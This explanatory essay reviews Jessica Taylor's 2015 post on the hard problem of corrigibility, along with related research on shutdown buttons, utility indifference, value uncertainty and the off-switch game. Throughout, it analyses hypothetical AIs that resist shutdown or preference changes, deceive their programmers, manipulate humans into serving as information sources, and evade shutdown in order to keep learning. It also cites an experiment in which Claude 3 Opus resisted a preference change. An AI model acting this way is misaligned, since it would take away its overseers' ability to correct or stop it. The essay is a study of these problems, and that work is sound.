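# Jessica Taylor's "A first look at the hard problem of corrigibility" (2015)

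## The question: can an AI be made to want correction?

"A first look at the hard problem of corrigibility" is a short post that Jessica Taylor published in October 2015, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on keeping very capable AI systems in line with what people want. It calls an AI corrigible if the AI does not resist or manipulate its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Taylor asked whether an AI that is unsure what it should value would therefore want humans to be able to correct it. She concluded that simple uncertainty about the correct utility function is not enough to make an AI want this.

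The post takes about four minutes to read, and Taylor argues by cases, without formulas or theorems. GreaterWrong (2015), a mirror of the LessWrong forum, dates it to 15 October. Taylor wrote it for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had opened to the public for technical discussion in March with *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Readers there already knew the earlier attempts at the problem, and her question is hard to understand without knowing them.

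A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. An agent with such a function takes the available action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the numbers for that action's possible outcomes. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. Saying that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its expected utility is higher with the thing than without it.

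An agent of this kind has a reason to protect its goal, almost regardless of what the goal is. *Corrigibility*, a page on Arbital, a wiki where MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. Suppose its programmers decide they would prefer bottle caps and start reprogramming it. The agent judges this plan by its current function, which counts stamps. If it would gather, say, 1,000 stamps when left alone and only 10 before the change, it would end up with 990 fewer stamps. The reprogrammed agent would give bottle caps a high score, but the current agent is still counting stamps. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares compare this to a pill that makes people enjoy murder. Most people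 would refuse it, even though they would have no regrets after taking it.

The same reasoning gives the agent an incentive to deceive its programmers. If it discovers that they meant to give it some other goal, admitting the mismatch will probably get it reprogrammed, so by default it does better by hiding it. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. They write that people who followed the subject had expected that sort of result since the 2000s.

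### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. The phrase "what its creators regard as" matters, because it leaves the agent no room to decide that a given correction is a mistake and so doesn't count. They set at least four requirements:

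- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it while it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

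Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has an incentive to deceive its programmers, so they reject keeping the original goal and subtracting points for deception. Under that penalty, the agent would still gain from changing its programmers' minds, and would have reason to search for methods that fall outside the written definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

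They studied a crude form of correction, a shutdown button, to make the problem simple enough to treat mathematically. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, covers normal operation and is the programmers' first, untrusted attempt to write down what they want. A second, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent shuts down after a press, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, builds only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues U_N.

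The obvious combination is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. This fails because the agent can influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, and there is a 50% chance of a press. Interfering reduces the value of its normal work by 1, but lets it lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. These figures are illustrative, but Soares and colleagues prove the pattern.

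| What the agent scores after a press | Leave the button alone | Interfere to make a press unlikely | Interfere to make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| Whatever it would have expected by continuing | **10** | 9 | 9 |

When shutdown scores too low, the agent spends resources to keep people away from the button. When it scores too high, the agent spends resources to get the button pressed, for example by frightening the programmers. Setting the score at exactly 10 works only until the agent wins a lottery, which gives it a reason to guard the button, or suffers a setback, which gives it a reason to get the button pressed. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the target a knife edge because, given some innocuous-looking conditions, any small improvement on one side is enough to make the agent prefer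 that side.

The bottom row of the table shows utility indifference, a design that compensates the agent so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown. The idea goes back to Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a co-author of the 2015 paper. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would simply deal with the detonator first. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, the extra step would gain it nothing. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score after a press is U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

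f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E is the expected value. If the agent expects 10 from continuing and shutting down is worth 4 in itself, the correction is 6, and the agent gets credit for 10 either way. If the expected value of continuing rises to 30, the correction rises to 26. The agent therefore won't give up even a little value to change the probability of a press, and it shuts down after a press.

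That is an achievement, but the design has two flaws. The first concerns the agent's helpers. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. A version that ignores the shutdown button is worth 10 in normal operation, and a version that obeys it is worth 9.9. The agent picks the disobedient version. U_S may assign runaway machinery a value of -1,000, but the correction term grows by just enough to cancel the loss. So the agent won't accept even a trivial inconvenience to keep the button effective.

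The other flaw is that the agent plans as though a press could not happen, because the compensation gives futures with a press the value of futures without one. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, every future without a press is one with heads, so the expected value becomes 10 and the agent builds the arm. In a richer setting, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down in exactly those cases. The paper notes that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with helpers, but that its agents still act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

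### Allowing shutdown and wanting the option

Taylor grants that utility indifference appears to work in part, but she objects that it misses the intuition that first made people care about corrigibility. An indifferent agent allows people to shut it down. The intuition is that it should also want them to be able to shut it down if they choose. This is different from wanting the shutdown itself, which would make the agent useless and possibly dangerous, since it would have a reason to provoke one.

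This requires more than some definitions do. Arbital describes a stronger form of corrigibility, in which the agent would rebuild a broken shutdown button, but leaves it out of the main specification because programmers might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown. Still, the construction example lends some support to Taylor's complaint, because an agent that doesn't care about the button will let it decay as soon as maintaining it takes any resources.

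Yudkowsky uses "the hard problem of corrigibility" to mean the larger task of building an agent that sees itself as possibly flawed and so lets others correct it, without a separate rule for each case. Taylor's post starts from two paragraphs Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital. In the first, he describes what seems to a human like one simple idea. The agent should understand that it is flawed, that its methods for fixing itself may also be flawed, and that the programmer is a less flawed mind who should do the correcting, even when this looks like a mistake. He then says the agent should let the programmer make the change without steering what the change will be. It should not instead take the programmer apart to extract everything the programmer knows, or predict the ideal correction and carry it out by itself.

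In a longer statement, Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI should see itself as its builders do. They think that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything large or strange without asking. The AI should also doubt its own predictions of what they would say if it asked. This attitude is appealing partly because it might be simple to specify. Human values are complicated and particular to humans, but aliens who wanted a correctable AI might need the same principle. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could test it well enough to know that it would survive a jump in the AI's intelligence, and he preferred to have it as a second line of defence behind specific measures such as a working suspend button.

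In the second paragraph, Yudkowsky called for research. He suspected that the hard problem would be hard even to formalise, so he suggested starting with the obvious ways to model one agent as believing that another has information relevant to its goals, working out what the resulting algorithms do, and showing how they fall short. Taylor presents her post as part of that preliminary work.

### Why uncertainty looked promising

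Value uncertainty is the natural choice among the obvious models. The agent spreads its probability over several candidates for the correct utility function instead of having a fixed one. This fits the button problem fairly well. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares wish they had called the button problem the "preference-learning problem", since a press is one more yes-or-no answer from which an agent could learn what people prefer.

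A simple example shows the appeal. An agent might think its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20, depending on which utility function is correct. If it goes ahead alone, its expected utility is 8 − 4 = 4. If a person who knows the correct function will press a shutdown button in the bad case, the −20 becomes 0 and the expected utility rises to 8. A working button is worth 4 to this agent, so it would give up some utility to repair the button and would object if somebody removed it. The indifferent agent would give up nothing. This agent seems to want humans to have the option of shutting it down, without needing an added reward. Researchers later formalised this reasoning as the off-switch game. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, written by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues the year after Taylor's paper, expresses a similar hope that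 a system which believes only its operators know the right objective might be very careful in how it deals with them.

The words "and only they" matter because uncertainty does not produce deference unless humans have a special role. *Forum Digest* (2015), a summary of the forum's work up to that March, describes Armstrong's example of an agent that assigns equal probability to a utility function and its exact opposite, and will learn tomorrow which is right. Anything it does today for one goal hurts the other equally, so the only thing worth doing is gathering resources for tomorrow.

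Soares and colleagues at MIRI had already raised a further doubt with the example of an agent that is meant to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but is unsure how. The programmers assume that they can always complain if it misbehaves. But the agent is only trying to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so complaints may make it switch drugs, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off. It is uncertain which of its designers' options is best, but does not consider that they may have framed the question badly. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* makes the general point that an agent that learns its values within a framework for moral uncertainty still has an incentive to resist changes to that framework.

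This example is a little unfair to value uncertainty, because the designers have left the right answer off the list, and a defender could reply that a better list would fix the problem. Taylor's cases are more favorable to the idea. In them, a perfectly rational human has, or gradually receives, the information that the AI lacks, and Taylor considers how the AI would get it.

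## Taylor's models of the human, and why each one fails

Taylor puts the AI in the same world as one human and works out how the AI would behave under different assumptions about that person. In nearly all of her cases, the human is a "logically omniscient Bayesian utility maximizer". A utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A Bayesian gives every claim a probability and revises it by the rules of probability when evidence comes in. A logically omniscient person knows everything that follows from what they already know, so they could tell immediately whether a 300-digit number is prime. Taylor acknowledges that nobody is like this, but the assumption seems to favor value uncertainty, since a perfectly rational human ought to be the easiest kind to learn from.

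The cases differ in how much the human knows about their own utility function, whether the human knows that the AI exists, and whether the human is a black box. The AI can observe a black-box human from outside but cannot take them apart or read their brain.

| Case | The human | What the AI does | Why this falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a(i) | Knows their utility function and knows about the AI; black box | Receives the function from the human and maximises it | No real person could write the function down |
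| 1a(ii) | Knows their utility function but not about the AI; black box | Watches, and sets up situations that force revealing choices | It manipulates the human, who can't correct an AI they don't know about |
| 1b | Knows their utility function; not a black box | Takes the brain apart and predicts the human from then on | It no longer needs the human |
| 2 | Is unsure of their utility function and can't learn more | Maximises something like a weighted average | The average behaves like a known function, as in case 1 |
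| 3a(i) | Learns their values over time and knows about the AI; black box | Keeps the human alive and collects their moral intuitions | No real person could specify the intuitions |
| 3a(ii) | Learns their values over time, unaware of the AI; black box | Watches and manipulates, allowing for changes of mind | Same as 1a(ii) |
| 3b | Learns their values over time; not a black box | Predicts the intuitions the human would have had | It no longer needs the human |
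| 4 | Any of the above, but also unsure about mathematics | Works out a formula that the human supplies | The human must first turn their values into mathematics |

### A human who knows what they value

If the human knows their utility function and knows about the AI, the best thing they can do is tell the AI the function. Taylor expects a signalling equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which the human encodes the function, the AI decodes it correctly, and each relies on the other. The code would be optimal, with shorter messages for likelier functions. For example, if four candidates had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, messages of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits would average 1.75 bits. A real utility function would need a far longer message, and Taylor suggests the human might write it as a computer program.

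Taylor objects that no real person could write that program. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives an example of what happens when people try. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a system that would learn to recognise happy faces and voices and then act to bring about more of them. The easiest way to score well would be to build vast numbers of small animatronic dolls that look happy. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system could drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain. Each rule blocks one strategy, but the system is still maximising the wrong thing. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

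Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this setting in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot play a game in which both are scored by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the human may do better by teaching the robot than by simply acting on their own preferences.

In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48, and the robot starts out thinking every split of value between the two is equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. The robot concludes that they like paperclips a good deal more than staples and makes 90, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04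 on their own work, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

The hint only works if the robot recognises it as a hint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their best pair of strategies as what the human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and they leave how to reach that agreement to others. Taylor's equilibrium needs the same agreement. *Literal or Pedagogic Human* (2019) shows that a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching always does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake of taking a deliberate teacher literally. So if designers are unsure which kind of human they have, it is safer to assume that the human isn't teaching.

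In Taylor's next case, the human doesn't know about the AI. The AI has to infer the human's values from their behavior, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. Taylor thinks such models are unsuitable for corrigibility, because correcting an AI means interacting with it, and a human who doesn't know the AI exists won't press its shutdown button.

The AI also has a reason to interfere, because ordinary life seldom forces people to make the choices it would learn most from. Taylor therefore expects it to arrange them. It might set up trolley problems, in which a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. She says the AI will want to manipulate the human into being an efficient "morality sensor", an instrument for measuring what is valuable. Soares describes a different danger, which is that a system that models its operators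 may change what they want to make them easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to influence them doesn't help, because every question it asks them influences them a little.

The last version of case 1 no longer treats the human as a black box. The AI might learn the utility function faster by taking apart the human's brain, "literally or metaphorically", than the human could communicate it. A sufficiently powerful AI could then predict what the human would do in many situations and would no longer need to observe them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky called this the default result for an advanced agent that believes its utility function depends on its programmers.

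An AI that is unsure of people's values might spare them because they object to being disassembled, but their safety would then depend on probabilities that the programmers supplied. A reader on Arbital asked whether the agent would still disassemble people if most of its candidate functions gave enormous negative scores to nearly everything outside a small target. It might not. Suppose that reading the brain is worth 20 to the AI, and that the correct function may put a penalty of 100 on doing so. If the AI gives this a 30% chance, the expected penalty is 30 and it leaves the brain alone. At 10%, the expected penalty is 10 and it goes ahead. A harmless scanner would remove the penalty altogether, and the AI would be just as independent of the human afterwards.

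### A human who is unsure

In case 2, the human is uncertain about their own utility function and has no way to learn more about it. Taylor thinks this changes very little. Suppose the human gives 60% probability to one function and 40% to another. Plan A scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, and plan B scores 6 and 7. The weighted averages are 6 for A and 6.4 for B, so the human prefers B. A human who was certain that their utility function was this weighted average would make the same choice, so the AI faces the same problem as in case 1.

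Taylor hedges this by saying that the best action depends on one's approach to normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is valuable or right. The hedge is needed because doubling every number in the first function leaves its preferences unchanged but changes which plan has the higher average. Plan A now averages 12 and plan B averages 10. Somebody has to decide how to put the two functions on a common scale, and Soares notes that such problems strongly resemble the problem of combining votes. An AI could also combine the functions wrongly, and being unsure which one is correct would not make it doubt its method of averaging them.

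In case 3, the human gradually learns what is valuable, and Taylor treats their moral intuitions as observations of the true utility function. If the human knows about the AI, they report these observations as they come in. This case looks more promising because the AI can't get everything in one message, so it has a continuing reason to keep the human alive and listen. But the AI needs the human only as a source of observations, which gives the human no authority over the AI's actions. Taylor adds the practical objection from case 1, that real people would have to specify their moral intuitions for the AI and could not.

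Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later studied a similar situation mathematically in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A human faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. In each round the human asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the human sees the payout. When the robot correctly models the human as a learner, its best strategy tends to be to first play machines the human might not have tried, then let the human choose while it watches, and finally play whichever machine it thinks is best.

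One of their results is very close to Taylor's morality sensor. Suppose each machine pays either 1 or nothing, and the human asks for the same machine after a win and a random other one after a loss. Playing alone, this person would keep choosing bad machines a fixed share of the time. But the robot can infer from each request exactly what the last round paid, so the pair can do as well as the best possible player. It works equally well if the human asks for machine 1 after every win and machine 0 after every loss, whatever they would like to play. The robot then does well by treating the requests as measurements of the payoff rather than as instructions.

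If the human in case 3 is unaware of the AI, the AI has to watch them as in case 1, while allowing for decisions that change as they learn. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that doesn't allow for this. It assumes that the human already knows what they want, and always plays the slot machine they have asked for most often. The human asks for whichever machine has paid best so far. A few unlucky rounds on the better machine can then make both settle permanently on the worse one.

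Taylor expects the AI to manipulate this human as well. If the AI is able to read their brain, it can also predict the moral intuitions they would have reported later. Soares discusses a related plan, in which a system predicts what its operators would decide after hearing many moral arguments. He warns that a powerful search for arguments people will approve of might find some that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Asking the operators whether an argument is valid may not help, because a very persuasive bad argument could distort their judgement.

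In case 4, the human is also unsure about mathematics. They might write their utility function as an expression containing numbers that are very hard to compute, and leave the computing to the AI. The AI would need a good way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet settled, a problem known as logical uncertainty. Taylor objects that even if this problem were solved, the human would still have to reduce everything they care about to mathematics, and the AI's ability to compute wouldn't make that easier.

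### A rule that has to be right from the start

Each of these AIs has a rule that connects what the human does, says or is made of to the correct utility function. Taylor objects to both brain-reading cases and to learning by watching because they require that rule to be right from the start. The objection also applies to the signalling cases, since an AI that decodes the message wrongly will maximise the wrong function. The agent that Soares and colleagues imagined choosing between opiates and stimulants had the same weakness, since its uncertainty did not extend to the rule its programmers had given it.

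Smoking gives a simple illustration, though it isn't in Taylor's post. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose an AI starts with even odds on whether this person values smoking, and its built-in rule is that choices reveal values 99% of the time. It sees them light a cigarette and updates:

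P(values smoking | smokes) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

After the person smokes a second cigarette, the AI is 99.99% sure that they value smoking. Its arithmetic is correct, but its rule is wrong about addicts. If addicts who don't value smoking still smoke 95% of the time, the first cigarette should only have moved the AI from 50% to 51%. If the programmers notice the error and try to replace the rule, the AI judges the replacement by its current beliefs, and it is almost certain that the new rule would deprive this person of something they value. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, even though it began as uncertain as possible about whether the person values smoking.

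More observations of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they value. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would carry on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, so they argue that standard methods would not discover his true values even with unlimited data about what he would do in other situations. They also model Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for the human habit of overweighting the present never assigns this a high probability.

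The comparison suggests making the AI uncertain about the rule as well, which does help. If the smoking AI gives even a 10% chance to the correct account of addiction, the first cigarette brings its confidence to about 90% instead of 99%. But somebody has to include the correct account among the AI's hypotheses, and this is easier for addiction and procrastination, which psychologists have studied for decades, than for habits of mind that nobody has described yet. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to allow that its formula linking the programmers to its utility function might be wrong in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

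Later work gives some idea of how accurate the rule must be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred values, though under some conditions small errors stay small. The AI's description of the values themselves can also be wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through a game in which a single wrong sign in that description makes an AI that is learning a human's values ignore an instruction to shut down.

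### How far the argument reaches

Taylor surveys the obvious models, but she doesn't prove that value uncertainty can never make an AI corrigible. She rejects the signalling models because people can't write out their values, which shows that the models are unrealistic but not that the AI in them would misbehave. If the human could send the correct function, the AI would do exactly what they wanted and nobody would need to correct it. The brain-reading argument is stronger, because the AI dispenses with the human even when everything in the model works as intended. But it requires an AI powerful enough to read and predict a person, and a weaker one might keep needing the human for a long time.

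The assumption of a perfectly rational human is therefore also less generous than it first appears. People want to be able to correct an AI because they expect to make mistakes when they build it and explain things to it. A human who never makes such mistakes has little use for a shutdown button, so an AI that believes its human never makes them has little reason to preserve the button. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), several leading methods, including the training of language models on human feedback, still make part of this assumption by taking for granted that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. These methods don't all assume logical omniscience, so Taylor's argument doesn't apply to them directly.

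Taylor writes that the solution may involve a model of people who are bounded, or limited, in some particular way that makes them want an AI to be corrigible, though it may also look completely different. She doesn't say what the bound would be. To give an example that isn't hers, people might be unable to describe a good outcome in advance but able to recognise a bad one before it happens. An AI with that model of people would have a reason to show them its work before finishing and to keep the means of stopping it in working order.

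Researchers have since built models of bounded humans, mostly to learn what those humans want. Evans and colleagues model people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one example, an agent picks the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, and the model still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, argue for combining the game between human and robot with detailed models of human thinking. Neither is quite what Taylor asked for, since a model can predict people's weaknesses accurately without giving the AI any reason to let people correct it.

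Any such model would also be hard to check. *Human irrationality* (2021) points out that experimenters have no direct access to a person's true values. If experimenters are wrong about which irrationalities affect what a person does or says they want, they will misjudge that person's values and have nothing to compare the result with. The researchers therefore tested their methods on simulated people whose values they had chosen.

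## Why an AI that has learned enough stops deferring

The following year, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) put the hope Taylor had doubted into mathematical form. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they asked when a robot that is unsure of a person's values would let that person switch it off. They proved that if the person makes no mistakes, the robot never does better by refusing. But its reason to defer shrinks as it learns, and can disappear if people make mistakes or if the robot can learn about their values in some other way.

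### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows whether U is positive or negative, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
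- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot is trying to maximise the human's utility, so they share a score. Its incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. A rational human always allows a good action and always stops a bad one. By Theorem 1 of the paper, Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and it is positive if the robot also gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. In the earlier example of a plan that could be worth 10 or −20, Δ is 4, the value of a working button to the agent.

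Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information. Free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average, and the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. This only works if the human's choice depends on U. A robot turned off by lightning learns nothing about its plan, and a robot that expects the switch to be used independently of U likewise gains nothing by waiting.

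### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e, acting is worth 2p − 1, and switching off is worth 0. The robot therefore does best by waiting only while p is between e and 1 − e.

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time | Best choice with the second human |
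|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Switch off |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Wait |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Wait |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Act |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | Act |

With the second human, the robot stops asking once it is more than 90% sure that the action is good. Its goal and the human haven't changed, but it has learned more. With a human who never errs, the advantage of waiting over acting is 1 − p, which shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain but never becomes negative.

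The fixed error rate follows *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). It is crude because it means a person is as likely to misjudge a catastrophe as a trivial matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a formula in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Under that formula, someone who errs 10% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1 errs only about 1% of the time when it is worth +2 or −2. The robot would then keep waiting until it was almost 99% sure. That is reassuring if people can recognise when the stakes are high, but they may not be able to with a system they don't understand.

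A robot should sometimes refuse to be turned off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler turn it off, since its task is clear and a toddler's judgement is poor. An AI far more capable than adults might see their judgement in much the same way.

Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty gives it a stronger reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

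The result for a perfect human also depends on questions carrying no penalty. If each question carries a penalty of 0.02 in the example above, the robot stops asking even a perfect human once it is more than 98% sure. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, similarly prove that if messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, however rational the human is.

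In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The robot estimates the human's values from these choices and then acts, defers or does nothing. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, deferring can be the robot's best option only if it is uncertain about their values, and even then it may not be. In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's values never deferred.

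The way people collect these choices can make the problem worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers people who compare pairs of chatbot answers and must pick one from each pair. Someone who can't rank two answers may pick at random and reverse the choice later. This looks like an error to the AI and weakens its reason to defer. The researchers show that if people can leave such pairs unranked, a rational person no longer looks error-prone.

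### When the AI has private information

Theorem 1 assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

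| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human allows it only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1 over all four cases.

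The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When asked, the human can then infer that the code is modern, and stops it on version 1.0. The average rises to 7/4, which is the best the pair can do, even though the AI sometimes runs code that the human would have stopped.

The obvious remedy is to let the AI tell the human what it knows. If it could report the type of code, the human could make every decision correctly and the average score would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best strategies when the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full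 number, the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average score rises from 1 to 4/3.

These refusals all increase the human's payoff in the game, but they become worrying if that payoff leaves out something the human cares about. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's values only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself. Yudkowsky's main objection to value uncertainty concerns this possibility, and the brain-reading AI in Taylor's post is an extreme case of it.

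Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that starts with three equally likely candidates for its correct utility function. It believes that people tend to act in ways that score fairly well on the correct function, whichever that is. The AI begins to pursue the first candidate and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first candidate is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. The scores below are illustrative, and 1 is the best possible result under the correct function.

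| The AI's policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess one of the two remaining candidates (1 if right, −0.6 if wrong) | 0.2 |
| Find a compromise between them | 0.3 |
| Shut down and leave things to the humans | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which candidate is right, then pursue it | 0.95 |

Without the last row, the AI would shut down willingly. It thinks humans are much worse than it is at achieving good results, but they would at least be working towards the right thing. This holds only if the candidates conflict. According to Arbital, an AI choosing between paperclips and staples could fill half the universe with each and probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do.

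In the last row, the AI no longer has a reason to shut down. It only needs to expect that it will learn, so it may resist before it has learned anything. Suppose it thinks an attempt to avoid shutdown has a 50% chance of working, and that failure means being shut down. The attempt is still worth 0.775, compared with 0.6 for giving in. Arbital makes the general point that if people can predict what an AI will want after seeing all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict it too and will act on it now.

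This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the human in the theorem presses the switch only when stopping the robot is better than letting it continue. If the AI believed this about its programmers, it would conclude from their coming to shut it down that staying on to learn would turn out badly, and it would shut down. Arbital's AI believes only that people are fairly good at pursuing the right goal. It expects to do better than they would, so it regards the shutdown as a mistake, as the car would if the toddler pressed its switch.

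Arbital argues against solving this by giving the AI uncertainty that it can't resolve, because that would undermine its reasons for deferring. The AI defers only if it thinks that human behaviour depends on which candidate is correct, but then it can learn the answer by watching people. If people's behaviour would be equally good under all the remaining candidates, the AI learns nothing from it, but can probably find something that is even better under all of them. If the uncertainty has no connection to human behaviour, the AI has no reason to consult people. It will eventually settle on the weighted average of the candidates and treat that as a fixed goal, much like the AI in Taylor's second case.

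A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn.

### Could the AI be right to refuse?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper, disputed Yudkowsky's conclusion in an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the off-switch paper. He also thought that critics undervalued the progress made by having an AI learn values instead of having people write them out. He pointed out that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct.

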